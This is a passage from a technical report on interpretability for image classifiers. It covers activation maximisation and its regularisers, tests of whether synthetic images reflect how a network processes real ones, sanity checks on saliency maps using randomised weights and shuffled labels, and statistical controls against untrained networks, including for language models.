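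### A first-layer unit gives back its own filter

Doubling an image's contrast doubles a linear unit's weighted sum, so without some limit the response could rise for ever. Erhan and colleagues rescale the image after every step to a fixed norm ρ, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. They set ρ to the average norm of the training images. For a first-layer unit with weights w and bias b, the best patch x follows in three steps:

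1. The response is w·x + b, and w·x = |w| |x| cos θ, where θ is the angle between the weights and the patch.
2. The weights and bias are fixed, and |x| has to equal ρ, so only θ can change.
3. The cosine is largest when θ is zero, which means that the patch points in the same direction as the weights.

The answer is therefore

x* = ρ w / |w|

or, as Erhan and colleagues put it, a pattern proportional to the filter itself. The program finds it because the gradient is w for every image. Each step adds a little more of the filter, and the rescaling gradually shrinks the starting noise.

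Like the noise averages, a synthetic image for a first-layer filter shows nothing that a plot of the weights doesn't. It can also mislead in the same way, as with the two-pixel filter whose negative weight is there only to subtract the lighting. But the first layer is a good place to test a synthesis program, because the right answer is known. If you run the program there with all its regularisers switched on, any difference between the result and the filter comes from the settings.

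The kind of limit also matters. If every pixel must stay between 0 and 1, the best patch is white wherever the weight is positive and black wherever it is negative. Filters with rows of (−1, 0, 1) and (−0.1, 0, 2) then give the same picture. Erhan and colleagues tried this limit for higher-layer units on MNIST and got worse results.

A second-layer unit can have several best images. The unit described earlier, which adds the outputs of two opposite edge filters, responds equally to both directions, so the starting noise decides which edge the program draws. Either picture is more informative than the blank average that white noise gives for this unit, but someone who sees only one will think that the direction matters. Erhan and colleagues suggest running the program from several starts and showing all the results, keeping the strongest, or averaging them, though for this unit the average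 would again be blank.

"Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network" synthesised images from nine starting points per unit, using networks trained on MNIST digits and on 12×12 patches of photographs. Most starting points led to roughly the same pattern. The paper also tested each image on the other units and found that it mostly excited the unit it was made for. With 20×20 patches, different starting points no longer led to the same pattern. These networks were fully connected and had learned without labels, so a convolutional classifier may behave differently even on MNIST.

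### Why the image fills with noise

In large networks, following the gradient without a regulariser usually produces fine speckle, a "high-frequency" pattern that changes sharply from one pixel to the next. Yosinski and colleagues also list extreme pixel values and repeated fragments with no overall structure. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that plain optimisation still often gives high-frequency artefacts.

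One reason is that the optimiser takes no account of how common a pattern is in real images. Suppose the amount of a smooth pattern in real images has a variance of 100, the amount of a grainy pattern has a variance of 0.01, and a linear unit has a weight of 1 on each. On real images, the grainy pattern accounts for only 0.01 per cent of the variance in the unit's response. But under a norm limit, the image that most excites the unit contains equal amounts of both patterns, because their weights are equal. Training is unlikely to remove the weight on the grainy pattern, since it hardly affects the response to any training image. There are also far more grainy patterns than smooth ones. A 28×28 image can vary in 784 independent ways, and only a few dozen of these are smooth.

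The network's architecture also contributes to the speckle. Olah and colleagues point out that pooling, and convolutions that move more than one pixel at a time, produce chequerboard patterns in the gradient. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, it covers every second pixel twice and the others once, so the gradient tends to be larger at every second pixel. In the example network, each 3×3 pooling block passes the gradient back to only one of its nine positions. Olah and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the speckle forms.

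### What each regulariser adds

Each remedy suppresses one kind of artefact, and most leave a recognisable look of their own.

| Regulariser | What it suppresses | Look it can give the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking all pixel values at each step (L2 decay) | a few extreme pixels | low, even contrast |
| Blur, or a penalty on differences between neighbours (total variation) | speckle | soft blobs, weak thin lines |
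| Setting weak pixels to zero | faint background patterns | an object on an empty ground |
| Random shifts, rotations and rescaling | patterns that work only at an exact position | broader shapes, less fine detail |
| Concentrating changes near the centre | duplicated fragments | a single centred object |
| Searching only among images from a learned generator | anything unlike the generator's training images | realistic photographs |

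Blurring shows why it is hard to remove only the noise. A blur that replaces each pixel in a row with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's turns alternating black and white pixels uniform grey, which removes the speckle. But it also halves the brightness of a white line one pixel wide, while a bar three pixels wide keeps its full brightness in the middle. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that such methods weaken real edges along with the noise.

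Some settings determine part of the picture. In one series of images, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) set the weakest 20 per cent of pixels to zero at each step, so about a fifth of the image goes blank whatever the unit detects. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) restricted part of the optimisation to the centre of the image, which often produced a single centred object. The paper describes this as a bias towards objects near the centre. A viewer therefore can't treat the object's position, or the absence of other objects, as evidence about the unit.

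Learned generators produce the most realistic pictures, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which parts come from the network and which from the generator.

The optimiser can adjust the waves that make up an image instead of its pixels. Olah and colleagues use waves from broad to fine, scaled to have equal energy. In the example with two patterns, this amounts to adjusting two numbers, u and v, where the image contains 10u of the smooth pattern and 0.1v of the grainy one (10 and 0.1 are the patterns' standard deviations). The gradient is 10 for u and 0.1 for v, so a step of size η adds 10 × 10η = 100η of the smooth pattern and 0.1 × 0.1η = 0.01η of the grainy one. A step in pixels would add η of each.

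The amounts 100 and 0.01 are the weights multiplied by the variances, which is the formula given earlier for the activation pattern, up to a constant. For a linear unit, adjusting pixels therefore produces an image of the weights, while adjusting suitably scaled waves produces something closer to the pattern. Scaling the waves by their strength in real images brings back some of the correlations found in those images. This qualifies Olah and colleagues' argument that the method separates the causes of a response from things that merely accompany them. They were unsure whether switching to scaled waves only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser.

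A later variant, magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO), fixes the strength of every wave and adjusts only where its crests fall. This doesn't guarantee a natural image, because waves with natural strengths and randomly placed crests look like clouds, not like photographs of anything. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO and overstates its effect in saying that it keeps the image within the distribution of natural images.

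### Whether the network uses the noise

Regularisers are harmless if the speckle is only a by-product of the search. But if the network relies on patterns that look like speckle to people, a cleaner picture represents the network less accurately.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argues that networks use non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the label but that tiny changes to the pixels can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues altered training images almost imperceptibly so that an ordinary network assigned them to another class, then relabelled them as that class. Nearly all the new labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images still classified ordinary test images far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained information that also applies to unaltered images.

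The speckle in a synthetic image isn't necessarily something the network uses to classify real images. Some of it may come from pooling, or from weights that training never had reason to change. You can check this in a small classifier by slightly blurring the test images and recording the unit's responses and the network's accuracy. If neither changes, the unit's response to fine speckle doesn't matter much on real images. If accuracy falls, the network relies on fine detail, though that detail could be thin strokes rather than speckle. To help distinguish the two, you can add the speckle from the synthetic image to real images, no stronger than the grain they already have.

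Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to non-robust features by training it on images altered, within a small limit, to cause as many mistakes as possible. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined a ResNet-50 trained this way on ImageNet. In an ordinary ResNet-50, synthetic images produce much higher activations than any photograph. In the adversarially trained one, the gap was smaller, and for some units a photograph produced a slightly higher activation than the synthetic image. This suggests that part of the extra activation in ordinary networks comes from patterns that adversarial training suppresses. However, the synthetic images still looked clearly different from photographs, and the evidence comes from one adversarially trained model.

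Training a small classifier adversarially is quick and may give cleaner pictures. But those pictures would show what the new network's units respond to, so they can't be used as pictures of the original network's units.

### Settings for 28×28 and 32×32 pixels

The default settings used for ImageNet models don't suit small images. Olah and colleagues shift the image at random by up to 16 pixels and then again by up to 8. On an image 224 pixels wide, 16 pixels is 7 per cent of the width, but on a 28-pixel MNIST image it is 57 per cent, and the two shifts together can push almost the whole digit out of view. Scaled to the MNIST width, the limits become 2 pixels and 1 pixel. The rotations of up to 5 degrees and the rescaling by up to 5 per cent can stay, since neither moves the middle of an image edge by much more than one pixel.

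Penalties on fine detail need more caution on small images. A pen stroke in MNIST is often two or three pixels wide, close to the finest detail the grid can show, so a blur that removes speckle also weakens the stroke. If the image were enlarged to 224 pixels across, the same stroke would be 16 to 24 pixels wide, and a slight blur would barely affect it.

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) used a simpler recipe for small networks, with random shifts and rescaling, ordinary pixels, no penalty and 100 steps. This is a sensible starting point, but the objective summed the absolute values of the responses before ReLU. A response of −3 therefore counts as much as a response of 3, so the picture for an edge filter can show an edge in the direction whose response ReLU would set to zero.

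The software also required colour images, so the small networks in the study were trained on MNIST digits copied into three identical channels. The optimiser can then put a different pattern into each channel, which never occurred in the training images. It is safer to optimise a single grey image and copy it into all three channels at each step.

MNIST digits are white strokes on black, with pixel values from 0 to 1, but a synthetic image with only a norm limit usually has negative values too. The two-colour scale recommended for weights, with white at zero, lets a viewer distinguish negative pixels from those with no ink. It also helps to print the unit's response to the synthetic image beside its highest response to a real digit. If the synthetic image gets a response of 40 and the best real digit gets 6, the picture shows a unit far outside its normal range.

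### How a network processes synthetic images

A picture can excite a unit strongly and still be a poor guide to what the unit does with real images. Geirhos and colleagues call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualisations without changing its behaviour on relevant test data. Their formal version describes the converse failure, in which two units behave differently but have the same visualisation. They also show that it is possible to alter a network's visualisations while barely changing its accuracy.

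They also tested unaltered networks. If a synthetic image explains how a network recognises cats, it should excite roughly the same units as photographs of cats do, and not only the final "cat" neuron. The test used Inception-V1 and the neurons of its last layer, because each of them is known to stand for one class:

1. Pick ten ImageNet classes at random and make ten synthetic images for each.
2. Run these and the test photographs through the network, leaving out images that it classifies wrongly.
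3. In each of the 138 layers and sub-layers, compare the activations for pairs of images by rank correlation, which is 1 if both images put all the values in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.
4. Do this for photographs of the same class, for photographs of different classes, and for photographs paired with synthetic images of their class.
5. Rescale the results so that photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0.

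For example, if the correlation in some layer is 0.40 between photographs of the same class and 0.30 between photographs of different classes, a correlation of 0.31 between photographs and synthetic images gives a score of 0.1.

The score was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the network, where a photograph of a cat was about as similar to a synthetic cat as to a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza. The score rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

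To test whether synthetic images scored badly merely because they come from outside the training distribution, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other sets of photographs. One had the ImageNet classes but was harder for ImageNet models, and the other contained only objects outside those classes. In both sets, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than ImageNet photographs were to synthetic images, except in the last few layers. So an ordinary change of dataset doesn't explain the result, although synthetic images may differ from photographs by more than any such change.

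The test compares activations position by position, which could make synthetic images look worse than they are. The largest layer has 802,816 values, in 64 activation maps of 112×112. A synthetic image with three cat faces in the corners could excite the same filters as a photograph with one face in the middle and still have a low correlation, because the responses are in different places. Averaging each map before comparing would remove this effect. The score is also less informative in the earliest layers, where two photographs of cats needn't have much in common. The low scores in the middle layers are harder to dismiss, because those layers are supposed to respond to parts of objects.

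Passing the test wouldn't prove that a picture is right either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where all cows stand on grass. A synthetic image of a cow on grass would pass the test, but viewers would wrongly call the unit a cow detector.

In the example network, you can run the same test on the ten output neurons, using digit classes in place of ImageNet classes. The network has only a few layers, so "the first two thirds" has no real counterpart. You can't assume the result applies to hidden units, since Geirhos and colleagues tested only class neurons.

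### What the highest and lowest points can tell you

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what anyone could learn from perfect visualisations. Suppose a unit's response f depends on d pixels, and that f and each pixel lie between 0 and 1. A user is given the images with the highest and lowest responses, along with the two response values, and has to predict the response to any other image.

A guess halfway between a unit's highest and lowest values is never wrong by more than half the range. The first theorem shows that, for neural networks in general, no strategy can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit and any strategy, there is another unit with the same highest and lowest points for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

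A case with one pixel shows why. Take

f₁(x) = ReLU(2x − 1)

f₂(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x)

Both functions have their lowest value, 0, at x = 0 and their highest value, 1, at x = 1, so the user gets the same visualisation for both. But at x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1, so any prediction the user makes there is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the functions. The same example illustrates the second theorem, which states that the user can't even reliably tell whether the response to a new image is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

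| What the user knows about the unit | Can the value be predicted? | Can the user tell whether it is closer to the highest or lowest? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is part of a neural network, trained or not | no | no |
| It is made of linear pieces, or it never reverses direction as pixels get brighter | no | no |
| It is convex (curves only upwards) | no, but the guaranteed error is only a quarter of the range | no |
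| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | no | only if the limit is small |
| It is a weighted sum of two or more pixels plus a constant | no | no |
| It is a weighted sum of one pixel plus a constant, or always the same | yes | yes |

The fifth row is consistent with the earlier result that a linear unit's synthetic image is its filter, because the two cases limit the image differently. With two pixels between 0 and 1, the functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ are both highest when the first pixel is white and the second black, and lowest in the opposite case, yet on an all-white patch they give 1 and 0. If the image's norm is limited instead, the best image is proportional to the weights w. The highest and lowest values then determine the length of w and the bias, so the user can recover the unit completely. Geirhos and colleagues make this point in a remark on the theorem.

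These worst-case results show that misleading units are possible, but not that training often produces them. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn, but they leave open how common such units are. In experiments described later, people who saw synthetic images predicted a unit's responses better than chance. The theorems allow this for particular units and viewers.

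The theorems suggest that pictures should be more useful for units that behave more linearly, and Geirhos and colleagues found weak support for this in Inception-V1. They started from photographs that excited a unit and measured how much the gradient changed direction during optimisation. Across 84 units, viewers tended to make better predictions when the gradient changed less over the first few steps (a rank correlation of −0.36). The researchers also measured how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, but found no relationship with viewers' predictions. They call the evidence very preliminary.

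### Using synthetic images to form hypotheses

Neither group rejects feature visualisation. In a poster, Geirhos and colleagues recommend it for exploration and generating hypotheses, but not for confirming them. In their article, they advise always combining it with dataset images and other methods. Seven years earlier, Olah and colleagues had written that feature visualisation alone would never give a fully satisfactory understanding.

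The synthetic image for one GoogLeNet unit showed eyes and downward curves, and looked like the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then generated several images together, adding a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so they changed their description of the unit to fur texture. Dataset images broadly confirmed this description, and included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. The added term can also introduce unrelated details, including eyes, to make the images differ.

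Synthetic images can also point to features that top-activating examples leave out. Yosinski and colleagues describe a unit, in a network much like AlexNet, whose top nine images were all dog faces. Flowers were partly visible in the unit's synthetic images, and it also responded to flowers on a blanket in another picture. An MNIST puzzle later in the report is another case where such images helped.

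The researchers checked the idea against real images in both networks. For a small classifier, you can write a caption based on the synthetic image and then measure the caption's hit rate and false-alarm rate on new digits, as you would with a caption based on top-activating examples.

### Keeping synthetic images close to real ones

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose to stop looking for a single best image. They argue that penalising unnatural images still produces the one image with the best combined score, which may be atypical. For example, if every pixel in a white noise image varies independently around grey, the single most likely image is plain grey, but no sample looks like that.

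They instead draw many images from a distribution that favours those with a high activation but otherwise stays as close as possible to natural images. If p(x) is the probability of a natural image x, and s(x) is the activation it causes, the new probability is

q(x) = p(x) e^(β s(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how strongly activation counts. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to the natural images by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. A made-up example with four kinds of image shows the effect:

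| Kind of image | Share of natural images | Activation | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 2 | Share at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the feature | 90% | 0 | 42.6% | 2.5% | almost 0 |
| With a weak version | 9% | 2 | 31.5% | 13.8% | almost 0 |
| With a strong version | 1% | 4 | 25.9% | 83.7% | 0.1% |
| Speckle | one in a trillion | 10 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 99.9% |

Plain activation maximisation would always produce the speckle. The new distribution excludes it at moderate values of β, but not if β is too high.

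Zhou and colleagues get p from a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into realistic images in many small steps, and push each step towards a higher activation. They tested this on a large vision model, DINOv3, using features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder instead of single filters. For 100 random features, they compared their images with those from MACO and from a method that steers an image generator with text prompts, at similar levels of activation. Four people and two AI models rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of images showed a common idea. The people's average ratings were 2.92 for the new method, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for the text prompts.

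These ratings measure how clear the pictures are, not whether they help anyone predict what excites the feature. A generator that always draws recognisable things will score well on clarity even when its pictures suggest the wrong caption. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural images may hide unnatural patterns that the model uses, which is the same concern as with non-robust features. The method also takes more time and memory than ordinary activation maximisation.

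If trained on MNIST, the generator would learn to draw only digits. For a first-layer unit that detects vertical edges, it might produce a row of clean 1s, and a viewer could easily mistake the unit for a detector of 1s. Borji and Lin's structured noise, which contained faint digits, had the same problem.

With a dataset this small, you can apply the formula without a generator by giving each of the 60,000 training images a weight of e^(β s) and drawing nine at random according to these weights. With a moderate β, the selection includes weaker responses as well as the strongest, but as β rises, it narrows to the few top-activating examples. Every image is real, but the selection can't include a pattern that the dataset doesn't contain.

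## Comparing pictures from trained and untrained networks

Most methods for picturing a unit can produce something that looks meaningful even if the unit has learned nothing. The untrained control tests for this by applying the same method to the same architecture with random weights. If the picture doesn't change, what you see in it must come from the architecture, the method or the input image rather than from training.

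The comparison with an untrained network became widely known as a control through work on saliency maps, which mark the pixels in an image that, according to a given method, contributed to a response or decision.

### Tracing a response back to the pixels

The simplest saliency map shows the gradient of a unit's response or a class score with respect to the image, the same gradient that activation maximisation follows. Software computes it by passing a signal backwards from the unit or score to the image. The signal continues through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive when the image went through the network, because otherwise a small change to that input would not have changed the ReLU's output.

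The deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet, which Zeiler and Fergus published in 2014, uses a different rule. It ignores the ReLU's original input and lets the signal continue only if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced the same year, applies both rules. The table shows four cases, using the definitions in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018).

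| ReLU's input on the way forward | Signal on the way back | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a first-layer unit that responds to a patch, all three methods return the unit's own filter, apart from scale. They start to differ in the second layer, where some weights send back negative signals.

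Gradient maps usually look speckled, while guided backpropagation produces clean outlines. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) compares the two on a ResNet-34 and finds the guided version slightly sharper, with fewer high-scoring pixels. A sharper picture is easier to caption but isn't necessarily a better explanation of the network.

### Randomising weights and labels

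In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps before and after destroying what a network had learned. One of their networks, which closely resembles the example network in this report, has 32 filters of 5×5 in its first layer and 64 in its second, with 2×2 pooling after each layer, and then 1,024 fully connected neurons. They trained it on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, and reported a test accuracy of 99.2 per cent. They also tested a fully connected network on the same datasets and Inception v3, a large ImageNet network.

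The weight test replaces the trained weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting at the output, until none remain. Another version randomises a single layer and keeps the rest. After each change, the test makes a new map of the same image and compares it with the original map.

In the label test, they trained a second copy of each small network on the same images with shuffled labels, until it matched more than 95 per cent of those labels. The copy could only do this by memorising the training images, so its accuracy on test images was no better than chance. They then compared the two networks' maps of the same test images.

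They measured the similarity between two maps by rank correlation, either keeping the signs of the pixel values or taking their absolute values. For ImageNet, they also compared edge directions and used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. As a baseline for low scores, they compared real maps with random noise, and every score was within 0.005 of zero.

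| Method | After randomising the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | changes | changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM (a weighted sum of the last convolutional layer's activation maps) | changes | changes, becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | looks similar, but signs change | signs change, digit still visible |
| Guided backpropagation | almost no change | changes somewhat, but still credits most of the digit |

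Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass, while guided backpropagation fails, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. In one example, they applied guided backpropagation to a large network trained to estimate children's ages from skeletal X-rays. The picture was almost indistinguishable from the one they got with completely random weights.

Whether the methods in the third row pass depends on the measure. The rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random if signs were included, but it stayed high if signs were removed, and the structure of the image was still visible. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) therefore counts only two methods as having fully passed. The third-row maps still look like the image because both third-row methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values. An MNIST background is 0, so it stays 0 whatever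 the gradient is, and the digit stands out even if the gradient is noise.

### How a random filter finds edges

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training. The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar to that output. To see how a network with random weights can produce a picture that looks like edges, they analysed a network with a single filter, followed by ReLU and a sum over all positions.

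A row of eight pixels is enough to show the effect. Let the pixels be 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and the filter (0.6, −0.9, 0.1). On the black side, the response is 0. On the white side, it is 0.6 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.2, which ReLU turns into 0. Where the filter covers the patch (0, 1, 1), the response is −0.8, which also becomes 0. Only the patch (0, 0, 1) gives a positive response, 0.1, so the whole gradient comes from that position:

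0, 0, 0.6, −0.9, 0.1, 0, 0, 0

The map marks the edge, although nobody trained the filter to find one. If the weights had a positive sum, the white area would have a constant non-zero gradient, and the map would again change only near the edge. In general, the gradient at a pixel depends on which filter positions covering it are active. Positions within a uniform area are all active or all inactive, so the gradient there is constant. The filter's weights affect the details of the map, but the edges appear in any case.

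### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie and colleagues explain the more striking case of guided backpropagation. They start with an image patch y and a layer with very many random filters, whose weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero.

1. On the way forward, a filter w responds only if w·y is positive, which is true of about half the filters.
2. Split each filter into a part along the patch and a remainder at right angles to it. Whether the filter responds depends only on the part along the patch.
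3. Average the filters that respond. The remainders cancel, but the parts along the patch are all positive and don't. The average is a faint copy of the patch.
4. On the way back, the method adds each responding filter to the picture, multiplied by the signal from the layer above. Guided backpropagation has removed all negative signals, so the copy of the patch survives.
5. The same happens at every position, and the overlapping copies add up to something close to the whole image.

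This is the reverse of the noise averages described earlier, where averaging random patches gave back the filter.

The same steps explain the other methods. For the ordinary gradient, the signals in step 4 are negative as often as positive, so the copies cancel and leave noise. DeconvNet removes the negative signals, but it also adds the filters that didn't respond, and the average of all the filters is zero. Suppose the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the patch is (1, 0). The filters that respond, (1, 1) and (1, −1), add up to (2, 0), twice the patch, while all four add up to (0, 0).

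Max-pooling makes DeconvNet behave much like guided backpropagation. Pooling sends the signal back only to the largest value in each block, which is usually positive, so DeconvNet mostly adds filters that responded. The example network pools after both convolutions, so pictures from either method can mislead there.

Nie and colleagues tested the theory on a photograph of a cat, using random networks with one convolutional layer of 256 filters. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, and the other two methods produced noise. After they added max-pooling, DeconvNet also produced a recognisable cat. In a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden neurons, all three methods produced noise. Each neuron in that network has a weight for every pixel, and the number of units needed for a good copy grows with the number of weights per unit, so small filters help to make the picture clear.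 The example network's 32 filters should give a rougher copy than 256 would, but the small network of Adebayo and colleagues also has 32, and its guided backpropagation pictures still hardly changed.

Training does make some difference, though. Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of the photograph in VGG-16 with random weights, but left out much of the background in the trained network. Trained convolutional layers block patches that don't contain patterns such as edges. The picture stayed almost the same when the researchers randomised only the fully connected layers, when they computed it for a different class, and when they altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby". The gradient map changed greatly in the last two cases.

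This evidence is hard to reconcile with the claim by Adebayo and colleagues that guided backpropagation pictures do not change, however much of the model is random. A more careful reading is that the pictures reflect which patches the convolutional layers let through, but hardly anything about the decision. If you use guided backpropagation to show what a second-layer unit of a digit classifier has detected, you may mostly see the strokes inside the unit's receptive field, which a crop of the image would show just as well.

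### Objections to the test

A trained and an untrained network can produce the same picture even if the method works perfectly. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the digit is the only thing in an MNIST image. A map from a random network may highlight the digit because nothing else is there, and a map from a trained network should highlight it because it determines the answer. In causal terms, the task is a confounder, since it determines both what the network learns and which images the maps show.

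Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the right map is known and differs from an outline of everything in the image. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST digit. They trained one network to recognise the addition and another to recognise the digit, each to 99 per cent accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both highlighted the object that each network was trained to recognise, and the maps looked different from those of a random network. In another task, the input to a ResNet-18 was a pair of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Both methods highlighted only the relevant photograph when the network was trained, but highlighted both photographs when it was random.

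These results come from inspecting example maps, not from measuring their similarity. They also don't refute Nie and colleagues' theory, because the baboon never determined the label in that task, so the convolutional layers could have learned to block it for every class. A harder test would use an image with two digits and a network trained to report both. If guided backpropagation still gave the same picture for either digit, it would be insensitive to the decision even when the network needs both digits for its task.

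Yona and Greenfeld draw a further conclusion, that the check may be too weak to choose between methods, since both pass once the task is right. The network may matter as well. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the randomisation tests to networks that locate objects, and found that one of them, EfficientDet-D0, gave good explanations that passed. (It lists the ordinary gradient among the methods that failed in 2018, but Adebayo and colleagues report that it passed.)

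Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the scoring. The pattern part of SSIM is roughly

2 × covariance of the two maps / sum of their variances

If each map has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.6, the score is 0.6. If a method ignores the network and draws fresh random noise each time, the covariance and the score are both about 0. The test counts a low score as a success, so this useless method gets a nearly perfect result. Gradient maps in ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they do so well on the test. You can guard against this by also comparing maps from two copies of the network trained from different random starts. Maps that are mostly noise will differ between these copies too.

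Their other objection concerns networks that are only partly random. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above can't either, whether or not they are trained. An accurate map should leave that pixel blank before and after the upper layers are randomised, so the map can't change completely. In a ResNet-34, which has connections that skip layers, randomising a single layer left the class scores clearly correlated with the originals, so a good map should stay similar too. This objection is much weaker for a fully untrained copy, which keeps none of the learned lower layers.

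Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation, despite its poor result in the randomisation test, predicted the effect of blurring parts of an image substantially better than the gradient. This evidence in its favour is weaker than it looks, because blurring the main object in a photograph usually worsens the network's performance whatever the class, so an edge detector might also predict the effect fairly well.

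### Dead salmons and p-values

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested a great many places without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same kind of problem, since many of its methods find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. It recommends turning the untrained control into a statistical test:

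1. Before looking at any results, choose a score, the images and all settings.
2. Compute the score on the trained network.
3. Make B untrained copies, each with fresh random weights, and run exactly the same procedure on each.
4. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network, and call this number k.
5. The p-value is (1 + k) / (B + 1).

If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 networks, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/20, or 0.05, with 19 copies and 0.01 with 99. The copies need no training, so even 99 take little compute for a small classifier.

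The score used to compare trained and untrained networks should match the claim being tested. For a claim about a layer, it could be the number of units that detect at least one concept from a fixed vocabulary. For a claim about a saliency method, it could be the share of the map's total attribution that falls on a patch planted in the training images, so the right answer is known.

Claims about a single filter need more care, because people tend to pick the filter that looks best. Suppose you score how closely each first-layer filter resembles an edge, and an untrained filter has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding some value. Among 32 independent filters, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 1 − 0.95³², or 81 per cent, so a trained network whose best filter just reaches that value is unremarkable. Comparing the best of the 32 trained filters with the best of the 32 in each untrained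 copy accounts for this selection. Testing all 32 separately, with the usual correction for 32 tests, would take at least 639 copies.

A low p-value applies only to the network you tested. To support a claim about the architecture and training method in general, you can train several networks and compare them with several untrained ones. If three trained networks all score higher than three untrained ones, the p-value is again 0.05, because there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six score highest. Reporting the scores themselves also helps, because a tiny difference can be statistically significant if the copies vary very little.

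### Controls for other questions

Comparing a trained network with an untrained copy can't show which part of training mattered, because the copy lacks everything that training provides. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several alternatives, most of which are in the table.

| Control | What beating it shows |
|---|---|
| Untrained copies | the architecture and the method don't produce the result by themselves |
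| Copies trained on shuffled labels | the result depends on the link between images and labels |
| Checkpoints saved early in training | the result developed later in training |
| One layer with fresh random weights | the result depends on what that layer learned |
| Random rotation of a layer's units | the result depends on single units, not only on the layer's overall information |

The result should also reappear in copies of the network trained normally from other random starts. If it doesn't, it may be an accident of one training run.

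Someone who says that a filter "learned to detect strokes because they identify digits" needs to compare it with filters from copies of the network trained on shuffled labels, as well as from untrained copies. As described earlier, training on random labels can also produce orderly filters, which would easily look more orderly than those of an untrained copy. The shuffled-label copies take longer to prepare because each one has to memorise the whole training set.

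A unit may matter to a trained network even if its picture looks no different from one produced by an untrained network, because networks with frozen random filters can still reach good accuracy.

### Random language models

Since 2025, most of the debate about this control has concerned language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied its test to simple classifiers trained on the activations of each layer of BERT, an older language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The classifiers all did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the input and survives a pass through random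 layers.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. They trained the autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For each feature, a separate language model wrote a description and then used it to identify the words that activated the feature. In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for random models as for trained ones. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while a control with random noise as input stayed near chance. The scores differed more between trained and random versions of the smaller models.

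Copies with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights were closer to the trained model, on several measures, than copies with its actual starting weights. Researchers who run such a test on a small classifier should therefore say how they drew the random weights.

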